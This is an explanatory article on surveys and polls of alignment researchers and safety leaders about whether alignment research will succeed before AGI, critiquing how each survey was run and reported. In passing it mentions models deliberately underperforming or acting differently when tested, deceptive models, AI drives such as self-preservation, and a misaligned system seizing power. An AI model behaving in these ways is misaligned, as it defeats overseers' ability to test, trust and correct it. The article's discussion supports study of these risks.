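# Surveys of alignment researchers on whether current research will succeed in time

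## Alignment research, its main agendas and the surveys of its researchers

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, and alignment research is the technical work on that problem. It forms a large part of AI safety. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series, defines AI safety as technical work to keep future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects. Since 2016, and more often since 2021, several groups have surveyed alignment researchers and the much larger community of AI researchers about how alignment research is going and how likely it is to fail. Nobody has a direct measure of how much of the problem remains, so these opinions are among the few pieces of evidence on whether it will be solved in time.

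The word "alignment" is slippery. Grietzer and Jha, whom *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* cites, would rather drop it, because people use it for six different problems. One is avoiding a takeover by AI agents; another is getting an AI to solve problems as its user or designer specified them; a third is making sure that AI leads to good outcomes for society in the long run. A researcher could quite consistently think that the work on following specifications is nearly done and that the work on long-run outcomes has hardly begun. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defines alignment as ensuring that AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests, which is a wider target than the intentions of a developer. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI.)

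Most of the surveys tie the question to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work or, in some versions, nearly all economically valuable cognitive work. The definition also varies between surveys. Field counts a system as AGI if it is better at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that surpassed the best scientists at research but could not wire a house would meet Field's definition but not the other one, so two people with identical expectations could give quite different dates.

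### Why timing matters

Alignment research succeeds in time if adequate methods for aligning powerful AI systems are available before those systems arrive. Whether a researcher expects success therefore depends on when they expect the methods and when they expect the systems. For example, one researcher might expect adequate methods in twenty years and AGI in thirty, while a colleague expects the methods in eight years and AGI in five. The colleague is much more optimistic about the research but would say the field will be late.

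The essay *How hard a problem is alignment?* reasons this way. It compares the person-years of effort behind earlier engineering projects, judges alignment harder than making steam engines safe and probably easier than the Apollo programme, and guesses that 10% to 20% of the work is done. If work continues at the present rate and superintelligence arrives when the author expects, the rest will not be finished in time. The essay proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate, which would bring *A* forward, and buying more time if possible, which would push *S* back. The percentage is one person's guess, and "percent done" is an odd measure for a problem whose full extent nobody knows.

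Other researchers think current work is already close to sufficient. Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* considers some of the biggest problems far from solved, but it also describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expects current strategies to be enough. As for how much time remains, Arb Research has collected company leaders' public statements. Those who have named a date for the full automation of AI research and development (or, in one case, for superintelligence) put it between mid-2027 and 2035.

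### Five research directions

Arb Research lists dozens of agendas, or lines of work with their own methods and goals. Five broad directions matter most for understanding the surveys.

Interpretability researchers try to infer a model's reasons and goals from its internal workings. The most ambitious break a neural network into interacting components, describe what each one computes, and then alter the components to check the descriptions. Full success would let them predict how a model will act in untested situations and find a hidden goal by inspecting the network. Researchers in a more modest strand, which Arb Research calls pragmatic interpretability, develop lightweight tools that catch particular problems, and would count that as success even without a full description of the network.

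Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI whose work people cannot easily check themselves. The goal is for supervisors to reliably catch errors and deception in work beyond their own competence. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, on the theory that true claims are ultimately easier to defend than false ones. In weak-to-strong supervision, researchers have a weaker model train a stronger one and measure where this fails.

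Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Some measure how long and complex a task a model can complete on its own, while others check whether it underperforms on purpose or behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. Good evaluations would let companies and regulators learn of a dangerous capability early enough to prepare for it. Evaluations alone do not make a model safer, which is one reason a researcher might rate them as very useful but not regard them as progress on alignment itself.

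Automated alignment research means using AI systems to do alignment research. If it works, the supply of alignment work grows along with AI capability, and *A* moves forward as *S* approaches. But somebody has to check the results, and the system that produces them may be the one whose alignment is in doubt. *How hard a problem is alignment?* expresses discomfort with letting AGI align itself unsupervised. Automated research therefore relies on scalable oversight. Arb Research lists debate and weak-to-strong supervision under "Make AI solve it", and a survey that uses such a category cannot separate opinions of oversight from opinions of automation.

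Agent foundations is the mathematical study of goals, decisions and agency. Researchers ask what it means for any agent to be aligned, and which designs are impossible. If the work succeeds, engineers could use its theorems to design systems that keep their goals even while modifying themselves. Little of this work depends on the details of current models, which its defenders see as a strength and its critics as a reason for doubt.

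These directions differ greatly in size. Arb Research estimates that the reverse-engineering strand of interpretability has 100 to 200 full-time workers and tests of capabilities have more than 100. Weak-to-strong supervision has between 2 and 20, and the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical programme close to agent foundations, has three. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, so the figures are rough, but the differences are too large to be explained by counting errors. A random sample of alignment researchers will therefore consist mostly of people in the large directions, who may well rate their own line of work more highly than outsiders do.

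The five do not cover the whole field. The largest number in the catalogue, over 500, is for what Arb Research calls iterative alignment, in which teams at most of the large companies routinely adjust a model's outputs during and after training. The case for this approach is that current models do not seem very dangerous and that alignment will keep pace if progress stays smooth. Anyone who accepts this has much less reason to think the field is late.

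### Whom the surveys ask

The polls draw on three groups. The first is safety researchers, who do the technical work. The best-known poll of them appears in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which reports two surveys run in 2024 by AE Studio, a for-profit company that also works on alignment. (EA, or effective altruism, is a movement concerned with how to do the most good.) The second group is safety leaders and organisation staff, who run, fund or work for the field's institutions. Many of them work on policy or strategy and do no research of their own. The third is AI researchers at large, most of whom have published papers on machine learning. For the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published in six leading conferences and journals.

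The last group is much larger than the others. An older essay, *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, estimated that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 people working on machine-learning capabilities, at a time when OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven members. Arb Research's estimates imply that the alignment field has grown a good deal since. At the older ratio, though, a random sample of 1,000 machine-learning researchers would have included about three who worked on alignment. When AI researchers in general are surveyed about alignment's prospects, nearly all the respondents work outside the field.

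The three groups can be expected to answer differently, for reasons that do not all push in the same direction. People mostly enter safety work because they already think the danger is serious, so their pessimism may predate their expertise. They also know the methods first-hand, including failures that are never published. Leaders see more of the field but less of any single experiment, and they have organisations to defend. Staff at AI companies may know of unpublished results and may also have a financial stake in the outcome. Researchers at large have less professional interest in whether alignment research succeeds, but many have never read any. Grace and colleagues caution that expertise in AI does not make someone an expert forecaster, which applies to all three groups.

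Field looked for the source of the disagreement and found that opinions formed two clusters. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while others see future AI as an agent that may develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Experts who held the tool view tended to be less familiar with the concepts of alignment research, and Field suggests that this unfamiliarity, more than considered disagreement, may explain some of the scepticism. However, the correlations are weak, and the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read the alignment literature. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, too few to say much about safety researchers in general, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

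### The vocabulary of surveys

A Likert item is a statement that people answer on a graded scale. For example, a librarian might ask members to respond to "The library is open when I need it" with one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An on-track item is a Likert item about whether a field is on track to reach its goal.

The librarian's list of 1,000 card-holders is her sampling frame, the list or channel from which respondents come. It already leaves out people who never got a card because the library was always closed when they were free. If she ignores the list and leaves forms on the front desk one Saturday, she gets a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach or who volunteered.

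Suppose she emails the whole list instead, and 100 people reply. Her response rate, the share of those asked who answer, is 10%. Suppose also that 200 members are unhappy with the hours and 800 are content, and that annoyance makes people more likely to reply. One in four of the unhappy members replies (50 people), but only one in sixteen of the content members does (also 50). Half of the replies are complaints, although only a fifth of the members have one. This is non-response bias, the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who do not. The low response rate alone did not cause it. If one in ten had replied in both groups, 20 of the 100 replies would have been complaints, matching the membership. Emailing 10,000 people with the same habits would not fix the bias either, because half the replies would still be complaints.

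Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% took part. Field warns that experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to answer. AE Studio recruited nearly all of its respondents through posts on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a site where much of the discussion of alignment takes place. This convenience sample has no response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the posts.

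### Four kinds of question

Whether the field is on track depends on both *A* and *S*, so a Likert answer alone does not show whether the respondent doubts the methods or merely expects AGI soon. It also does not give a probability. "Somewhat disagree" could come from a person who gives the field a 40% chance or from one who gives it 10%.

AE Studio asked separately whether a direction is promising. Calling a direction promising is mostly a comparison with the alternatives. A doctor can call one treatment the most promising available for a disease she expects to kill most of her patients, and an alignment researcher can think the same way about interpretability. Respondents may also mean different things by the word, such as that a direction is likely to work, or that it is short of people and therefore a good place for the next recruit.

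Unlike answers to an on-track item, forecasts of whether a method will work by a given date can eventually be checked against events, provided that the question states what counts as working. But forecasts depend on how the question is framed. For milestones of AI progress, the survey by Grace and colleagues gave half of its respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. The fixed-years version regularly produces later dates, and Grace and colleagues do not know whether either version is more accurate.

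The risk of catastrophe depends on much besides alignment research. Suppose a researcher gives alignment research a 30% chance of succeeding in time. She thinks that failure to do so would lead to catastrophe only 10% of the time, since governments might intervene or the systems might be less dangerous than feared. She also thinks that success would leave a 2% risk from people misusing systems that do what they are told. Her total is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.02, or 7.6%. She would disagree that the field is on track and still report a fairly low P(doom). David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has taken a similar position. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, and according to Transformer he did so even on the assumption that alignment research makes no further progress.

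## The 2024 AE Studio survey: is the field on track?

In early 2024 AE Studio asked alignment researchers whether their field was on track to solve alignment before AGI, and most did not think so. The company now advertises this result on its website in stronger terms than in the original write-up. Judging either version requires knowing who answered, what statements they were given and how AE Studio counted the replies.

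### How the survey worked

AE Studio recruited researchers through *Survey for alignment researchers*, a forum post that linked to an anonymous Google Form. The company expected the form to take 10 to 15 minutes, though one respondent took 30 and estimated that skipping the optional text questions would have halved that. AE Studio offered each alignment researcher who finished a $40 donation to an AI safety organisation of their choice and a personal report comparing their answers with everyone else's. By 9 March it had enough responses to stop donating for new ones. About 125 people took part, and Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), who work at AE Studio, write in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that virtually all of them came from a post on LessWrong. Their write-up covers only the alignment researchers, while the company's better-known one also covers a parallel survey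 of effective altruists.

Respondents first described their background and their role in the field. They then filled in standard psychological questionnaires on subjects such as personality, moral values and appetite for risk, because AE Studio wanted to know whether researchers' temperament helps explain which ideas they neglect. Finally, they gave their opinions on the field in five-point Likert items. Each opinion appeared twice, first as "I think X" and later as "I think the alignment community as a whole believes X", so that AE Studio could compare what researchers believed with what they supposed their colleagues believed.

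The donations give a rough check on who the respondents were. AE Studio paid the $40 only for eligible respondents, whom it defined as alignment researchers with current grant funding. Berg and colleagues report a total of $3,720, or 93 donations of $40. The breakdown by recipient also adds up to 93. AI Safety Camp was chosen by 37 respondents and SERI MATS by 26, both of which train new researchers, and the other 30 respondents chose one of four other organisations. So about three in four of the 125 respondents earned a donation.

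The other 32 or so were not necessarily amateurs. Some may have replied after the donations stopped, and a strict reading of the definition would exclude a salaried researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic. In a reply to a critic, AE Studio said that about 80% of the sample had funding of some kind and that about 75% had done alignment work for more than a year. The company kept everyone in the analysis and reports that stricter criteria make no statistical difference to its main findings. Still, a reader who pictures 125 professional researchers has the wrong number in mind. (How well even the 93 represent the field is a separate dispute, which concerns the way AE Studio recruited them.)

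### On track, and coverage of the possible approaches

Respondents most often answered "somewhat disagree" to the statement "Current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before we get to ...". Berg and colleagues write that alignment researchers generally do not believe this statement. They also report that respondents do not think current agendas give strong coverage of the space of plausible approaches.

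Neither write-up gives percentages for these two items in its text. AE Studio published the full distributions as charts, and the anonymised answers are public in *Alignment survey dashboard*, a code repository that also holds the program behind the company's online analysis tool. The most common answer is weak evidence of what the group thinks, because with five options and 125 people, an answer could be the most common with only 26 votes, about a fifth of the total. "Generally do not believe" is a stronger claim, but it could describe anything from a bare majority to near unanimity, and it does not separate people who disagreed from those who chose the middle of the scale.

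The statement itself is also ambiguous. Neither write-up defines AGI or what would count as solving alignment, although researchers use both terms in several ways. Berg and colleagues do define "current alignment research" as everything in an earlier catalogue of agendas from the same series as Arb Research's. But when they illustrate the format of their questions, they omit the deadline and write only that alignment research is on track to solve alignment. Without the deadline, a researcher who expects success in 2060 could agree even if she expects AGI much sooner.

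The coverage item does not mention a deadline, and it is logically independent of the on-track item. A field could explore only a few approaches and still be on track if one of them is right, or explore every sensible approach and still run out of time. According to AE Studio, respondents did not think the field was trying everything sensible. Taken with the on-track result, this suggests that they were worried about plausible ideas going untried as well as about a lack of time.

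Poor coverage is a bigger problem if the untried ideas are good. An idea doesn't have to be very good to be "plausible", and a field with a few hundred people cannot pursue every plausible idea at once. A researcher might therefore report poor coverage and still approve of how the field divides its effort.

### Significant progress without a solution

Berg and colleagues also asked whether the field would make significant alignment progress before AGI arrives. Respondents were noticeably more hopeful than they expected one another to be. Berg and colleagues present this as the positive part of their write-up, but they describe researchers as optimistic, or at the very least not pessimistic, so the responses may lean only slightly towards agreement.

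The two results are compatible. A researcher might give the field a 90% chance of making significant progress before AGI and a 20% chance of solving the problem. She should then agree with the statement about progress and disagree with the one about solving the problem.

The gap between progress and solution is wide because significant progress can fall far short of a solution. A method that reliably detected one kind of deception would be significant progress by most people's standards, but it would leave most of the problem unsolved. The on-track item also covers only current research, while future progress could come from agendas that nobody had started in 2024. Someone who thinks the field is working on the wrong things but will soon change course can be pessimistic about current research and still expect significant progress.

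This explanation shows that the answers are compatible, but not that individual respondents reasoned this way. The respondents who were optimistic about progress and those who doubted that the field is on track might partly be different people. Neither write-up reports how many respondents gave both answers, though anyone could count them in the public data.

It is hard to say which item better indicates whether research will succeed in time. The on-track item is the relevant one if safety requires a complete solution before the first AGI system, because significant progress would not be enough. But if partial methods reduce the danger in proportion to how good they are, the progress item is more informative than its place at the end of the write-up suggests. The survey did not ask respondents which of these they believed.

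### AGI within five years

Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, which from early 2024 meant by early 2029. Answers on superintelligence within five years had a similar distribution. In the body of its write-up, AE Studio says that most researchers "do not actively expect" AGI in that period. The heading over the same result is less careful, saying that alignment researchers think AGI is more than five years away. A respondent who chose the middle answer fits the description in the body but not the one in the heading. Likewise, someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2029 does not expect it by then, but would hardly say that it is more than five years away.

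The distinction affects how to interpret the on-track item. If most researchers had confidently expected at least five more years before AGI, their doubts about the field would mostly concern its methods, or problems that take much longer than five years to solve. But a researcher who puts a 40% chance on AGI by 2029 could rate the methods quite highly and still think the field was running too great a risk of being late. Some of the disagreement with the on-track item may come from such researchers. AE Studio argues that if most researchers are planning for more than five years, funders might also support faster agendas in case AGI comes sooner.

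### Support for a pause

More than 60% of respondents agreed that "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Berg and colleagues think this fits naturally with the on-track result, since delaying AGI is one remedy if the research will not be ready by the time AGI arrives.

When AE Studio posted its results on the EA Forum, a reader objected that the pause item was double-barrelled, meaning that it combined two questions but allowed only one answer. A researcher who wants companies to release models half as often and one who wants an immediate halt would both agree with it. AE Studio replied that it had wanted to learn whether researchers find the current pace of progress acceptable, and that the "or" made no real difference for this purpose. It conceded that the item cannot show how many support a full pause. The reply is reasonable for that purpose, but the 60%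 should not be cited as support for a halt.

Another reader used the public tool to split the respondents by whether they had published a paper. About 55% of those who had published supported a pause or slowdown, compared with about 75% of those who had not. The size of the majority therefore depends considerably on who counts as an alignment researcher.

Support for a pause also depends on more than technical judgement. AE Studio trained a classifier to predict respondents' answers to survey questions from their answers to personality and moral-values questionnaires. The most useful single predictor for the pause item was the respondent's score on a liberty scale, where high scorers value individual freedom and resist government control. That predictor may still be weak, so the result does not show that political values decide how people answer. But two researchers who agree on the field's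 chances could easily answer the pause item differently, so the item is a poor substitute for asking about those chances directly.

### What researchers supposed about one another

AE Studio was most surprised by the predictions. Respondents guessed the community's ranking of research directions very well, but misjudged its opinions on several other matters:

| Statement | Respondents' own answers | Their predictions for the community |
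|---|---|---|
| There will be AGI within five years | Most did not agree | Agreement |
| The field will make significant progress before AGI | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Little hope |
| Advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive | Fairly strong disagreement | Agreement |
| Alignment should be a more multidisciplinary field | More than 55% agreed | Lukewarm |

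Researchers in the survey thought their colleagues expected AGI sooner than they did and were more pessimistic about progress. AE Studio had been looking for something like the opposite pattern, the false-consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their opinion. Psychologists call what it found pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject an opinion that they believe most of the others hold. This can arise when the people who hold the opinion write and talk more than everyone else. A researcher who reads alarming forum posts every week may mistake them for the average view. The survey has no direct evidence that this is the cause, although some respondents complained in written comments that a few thought leaders had too much influence on the field.

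Comparing respondents' predictions of what the community believes with their own opinions could show a difference even when nobody was mistaken. Suppose six of ten researchers somewhat disagree with a statement and four somewhat agree. Asked what the community as a whole believes, all ten might sensibly answer "somewhat disagree". The chart of predictions would then show all ten in one column, while the chart of opinions would show six in one and four in another. AE Studio partly acknowledges this problem when it suggests that a future tool might let people predict the whole distribution. The problem cannot easily explain the results on AGI or on mutual exclusivity, though, because there the predictions fall on the opposite side of the scale from the respondents' own opinions.

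The answers on mutual exclusivity also call for caution because two respondents told AE Studio that the questions about capabilities and alignment were unclear. Some people might have taken "mutually exclusive" to mean that one piece of research cannot do both, and others that a person or company cannot. AE Studio interprets the answers to mean that researchers think capabilities are advancing so quickly that alignment work can hardly speed them up. That is possible, but a respondent could also disagree with the statement because some techniques make a model both more useful and better behaved.

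A more serious difficulty is that AE Studio treats the own answers of about 125 respondents as the "ground truth" about the whole community. If the sample differs from the field, a prediction that does not match the sample may still be right about the field. For instance, researchers who thought AGI was three years away might have been less willing to spend half an hour on a personality questionnaire. Respondents who predicted that the community expected AGI soon would then have been right, but AE Studio would have marked them wrong.

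Something like this may have happened in the parallel survey of effective altruists, which used the same design and recruited respondents in a similar way. Those respondents rated AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare, but predicted that the community would rate AI risk highest. A commenter on AE Studio's EA Forum post cited a much larger series of surveys of effective altruists, run by Rethink Priorities. In those surveys, the roughly 500 people who worked at EA organisations and the roughly 800 who did direct work both gave the highest priority to AI risk and biosecurity. The predictions in AE Studio's survey thus fit the independent data better than the respondents' own ratings did.

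AE Studio replied that the surveys had asked different questions. A person can call every cause promising without being able to call them all top priorities. AE Studio agreed that it would give more weight to the Rethink Priorities results on priorities when making practical decisions. No comparable second survey exists for checking the alignment researchers' predictions, so it is unclear whether they misjudged their colleagues or most of those colleagues did not respond.

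### AE Studio's interest in the result

AE Studio's *The Neglected Approaches Approach* sets out the company's strategy. AE Studio first planned to spend its consulting profits on brain-computer interfaces, hoping that people with greater abilities would be better at solving problems such as alignment. As it came to expect AGI sooner, it moved towards technical alignment work, especially on agendas that it considered promising and that few others were pursuing. A finding that alignment researchers doubt the current agendas is therefore convenient for AE Studio, because it supports the company's case for trying different ones.

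Berg and colleagues disclose that they are personally excited about neglected approaches, and say they have tried to keep the results separate from their own views of what they imply. Their main conclusion is still that the on-track and coverage results further support pursuing such approaches.

That conclusion depends on why respondents doubted the field. New ideas are the obvious remedy if they thought the existing agendas could never work. But if they thought the agendas would work too late, starting on unfamiliar ideas is one of the slower responses, and it would make more sense to put more people on the agendas closest to success or to slow down AI. The coverage item somewhat supports the case for new ideas. However, respondents rated theoretical work lowest of the broad categories, and Berg and colleagues accept that most neglected approaches would probably be theoretical. They suspect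 that researchers prefer other work partly because it brings quick, measurable and prestigious results. This may be true, but the survey has no item that tests it, and one could explain away almost any unwelcome ranking this way.

The handling of the written comments raises a similar concern. Respondents could say what they thought the field neglected and why, and these comments are probably the survey's best evidence on the reasons behind the on-track answers. Berg and colleagues had a language model summarise them, because there were so many and because they themselves had strong opinions on these questions. They then chose four takeaways, which they call "opinionated", from the summary. One is that the field lacks coordination and has no objective measure of whether research is having an effect. Another is that respondents wanted more help from cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists,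 and Berg and colleagues were pleased that the comments mentioned brain-like AGI, a research direction that draws on neuroscience. AE Studio also published the anonymised comments, so readers who distrust the selection can make their own.

Berg and colleagues describe the project as exploratory and as a first pass over the data, and they ask others to repeat it with narrower questions. The company's joint write-up gives a factor of about 2.5 for how much effective altruists overestimate the value their community places on intelligence, and the effect was stronger among them than among alignment researchers. The alignment-only edition gives the same factor for alignment researchers. The figure seems to have been carried over when the text was adapted. This doesn't affect the on-track item, but it is a reason to prefer the raw data to the prose.

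### How the result became "fewer than one in ten"

The phrase "fewer than one in ten" appeared on AE Studio's alignment website after the two 2024 write-ups, neither of which uses it in connection with the on-track item. In an earlier version of the page, AE Studio wrote that when it surveyed "top alignment researchers", fewer than one in ten believed that today's methods would solve the core problem. In a surviving copy of the page, AE Studio linked the words "one in ten" to the 2024 write-up, so it meant that survey. On the current page, under the heading "Why this work", AE Studio writes that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect "today's methods" to be enough before AGI arrives, but it no longer mentions a survey in that sentence.

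The figure of below 10% most likely comes from the share of respondents who somewhat or strongly agreed with the on-track item. That would be at most 12 of 125 people, which is compatible with "somewhat disagree" being the most common answer. The published text gives no percentages for this item, so the figure can't be checked against it. If the data show that 12 or fewer people agreed, the figure describes the sample correctly, but the wording around it could still be inaccurate.

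The item had a neutral answer, so "fewer than one in ten believe" does not mean that more than nine in ten disbelieve, though readers may well take it that way. Twelve people agreed, and the remaining 113 could be 100 who disagreed and 13 who were neutral, or 70 and 43. The statement would be true in both cases, but the first would suggest a rather more pessimistic field.

"Today's methods" also differs in meaning from "current alignment research". On the current page, AE Studio next describes the failings of reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), refusal training and filters on a model's output. Companies already use these techniques, while researchers are trying to find better ones. A researcher might easily think that today's techniques will never suffice but that current research will replace them in time. She would agree with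 the on-track item and reject the claim about today's methods. Since hardly anyone would do the reverse, the share who believe in today's methods is probably no larger than the share who agreed with the item. The slogan may be true in that respect, but AE Studio did not ask respondents about today's methods.

Generalising from the respondents to "alignment researchers" is harder to defend. Even if the 125 had been a random sample, 12 people agreeing would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 16% for the whole field, so the true share could easily be above one in ten. But they were volunteers from a forum, so such an interval does not properly apply. "Top" does not describe them well either. About 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, but most were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more.

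Describing the survey's results in the present tense is also a problem, because the answers date from early 2024. Transformer reported in 2026 that some researchers now think most of the work of alignment is done. It named only a few of them, and they may be unusual, but AE Studio's 2024 answers cannot show how many others have changed their minds since.

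## Polls of safety leaders, organisation staff and small panels

Several other groups have polled safety researchers and leaders through their employers or by invitation. These polls are smaller than AE Studio's, and none repeats its statement about solving alignment before AGI. The groups instead asked related questions, such as how likely too little research is to lead to disaster and whether the field needs more research.

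### The risk from too little research

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit best known for theoretical alignment work, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risk from AI. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives of OpenAI, DeepMind, two university groups and the funder Open Philanthropy passed the questions on to colleagues who researched long-term AI topics. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports 44 answers.

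The first question was how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. The second question was how likely it is that the same outcome will happen because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%.

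The first question comes close to asking whether research will succeed in time, because answering it requires judging whether the research will be good enough when it is needed. It also avoids two problems with AE Studio's on-track item, because it needs neither a definition of AGI nor a date. The deadline is whenever the damage becomes permanent. To explain "enough", Bensinger asked respondents to imagine an otherwise similar world that made a huge effort on technical safety, for example one in which ten thousand top researchers, running as brain emulations, worked on it for 200 subjective years well before AGI. Respondents were then to say how likely it was that our future would be drastically worse than that world's.

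Still, an answer is closer to a minimum for the chance that research falls short than to an estimate of it. The researcher in the earlier example, who expected alignment research to fail but thought that failure would seldom lead to catastrophe, would have answered only about 7%. The median of 20% therefore does not show whether most of the 44 respondents expected success. The minimum is only rough, because some respondents counted benefits beyond alignment. One gave 10% to the first question and 5% to the second, reasoning that such a large research effort might also have fixed the coordination failures behind dangers such as nuclear war.

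Several comments that Bensinger published explain a difference in the other direction. A respondent who answered 26% and 66% listed three ways AI could go wrong that more research would not prevent: whoever builds the decisive system might apply the solution badly or not at all, aligned systems might always be less capable and so lose out to competitors, or the alignment problem might have no solution. Another, who answered 20% and 90%, considered technical research necessary but far from sufficient.

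Answers also depended a good deal on how respondents pictured the hypothetical world. Bensinger had not specified whether the ten thousand researchers would build AGI themselves. One respondent assumed they would only hand over a blueprint, which the builders of AGI might ignore, and answered 15% and 30%. If the researchers had built the system themselves, this respondent would have answered about 30% to both questions, doubling their estimate of the risk from insufficient research.

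Answers to the first question ranged from about 2% to 98%. In 2017 Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than 10% to a very similar claim. In his survey, 19 technical and strategy researchers named one of those organisations as their employer, and 11 of them (58%) gave more than 10%, including 10 of the 15 technical researchers. Bensinger thinks opinion in the field had partly shifted since 2017, but he also took the result as a reason to doubt his original claim. Like AE Studio's respondents three years later, he had expected his colleagues to be more pessimistic than they said they were.

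Much higher figures came from Conjecture, a London AI safety company. Conjecture (2023) polled its own staff in April 2023 and received 23 responses. It asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI will cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median was 70% and the mean 59%. A second question covered every way AI systems could bring this about, including deliberate misuse, and its median was 80% and its mean 71%. Nobody answered below 10% on either question.

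Conjecture notes that these estimates already account for safety work, including its own, and would presumably be higher without it. An employee who answered 70% to the first question therefore expected that alignment research would probably fail or go unused. Respondents' main complaint was that the questions had no time limit, though Conjecture suspects that most had roughly this century in mind. Eighteen employees estimated when AGI would arrive, most often giving 2030 or 2035. They were shown the community estimate of 2031 from the forecasting site Metaculus, which Conjecture thinks probably influenced their answers.

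The most recent of these polls took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering run by the Centre for Effective Altruism for leaders in the field. The organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

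| Poll | Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, May 2021 | Drastically worse future because of too little technical safety research | 44 | 20% | About 30% |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | Drastically worse future because AI does not do what its deployers intended | 44 | 30% | About 40% |
| Conjecture, April 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment because people cannot control AI | 22 | 70% | 59% |
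| Conjecture, April 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, misuse included | 22 | 80% | 71% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% |

The three polls in the table had different respondents and covered different outcomes, so they do not show a trend. Conjecture's figures come from a single workplace. The summit question is the least related to alignment research because it does not mention AI. One attendee attributed most of the probability to the wider effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after the collapse of civilisation. Others thought permanent disempowerment would not necessarily be bad if humanity's values survived.

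### How research might have averted a catastrophe

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for FAR AI, a research non-profit. To find out what the research would have to achieve, he asked them to imagine a world in which AI would have caused an existential catastrophe if not for the safety community's efforts, and to say what the community had done to prevent it (McLean 2024, *Big Picture AI Safety*).

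Eight of the 17 interviewees named technical solutions. Five of these eight meant thorough safety tests for the most advanced models, including evaluations, interpretability and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and four mentioned scalable oversight. Regulation came up in seven interviews, a better general understanding of AI in four, and slower development in three. About six interviewees thought the community would have spread a safety mindset and safety tools among AI developers. People could give several answers. McLean warns that interviewees who didn't mention a subject did not necessarily disagree with those who did, because not every subject arose in every conversation.

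The most common proposal for regulation was to make developers test a model before they deploy it, which depends on technical research producing useful tests. Such tests might catch a deceptive model before it reached the public. A model caught this way would also serve as a warning, and researchers could use it to develop safer systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the interviewees, hoped that tests would show a trend towards danger several model generations ahead, so that a developer would have time to improve its security and inform the government.

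This plan doesn't require alignment to be solved by the time AGI arrives. It requires tests that detect danger, and someone with the power to stop a deployment who acts on the results. An expert who thinks this way could disagree with AE Studio's statement that alignment research is on track and still expect the research to prevent a catastrophe. The plan's weakness is that it is largely undeveloped beyond that point. If every new model failed the tests, developers would have to wait until someone found a way to build one that passed, and competitors might not wait.

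Ben Cottier, one of the 17 interviewees, wanted to buy time because he was not optimistic about finding good alignment strategies. He expected people to discover a safe way to build AGI eventually, but only after trying enough different approaches. Another interviewee suggested that if the first five or so AGI systems were sufficiently aligned, they might be able to stop a misaligned sixth from seizing power. Alignment methods would then only have to work on the first few systems. Daniel Filan, who was also interviewed, was sceptical of this.

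McLean asked interviewees to assume success, so their answers don't estimate how likely it is. He also tried to interview people from MIRI, who might have found the imagined world implausible, but none were available.

### What the summit's attendees wanted more of

The organisers of the 2026 summit also asked attendees when they expected AGI, defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median year for a 50% chance was 2033, and 73% of attendees gave 2035 or earlier. The median year for a 25% chance, which 48 people estimated, was 2030. The typical attendee thus saw a 50% chance that alignment research had about seven years or less before AGI, and a 25% chance that it had about four or less.

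Several attendees remarked that the definition includes manual work. One would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, because robotics seemed likely to delay the automation of manual work. An AI system could presumably become very hard to control before it could do manual work, so the earlier dates are probably the better guide to how long alignment researchers have.

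Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk of extinction or disempowerment, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Most of the disagreement must have other causes, perhaps how hard people think alignment is or how well they expect governments to respond.

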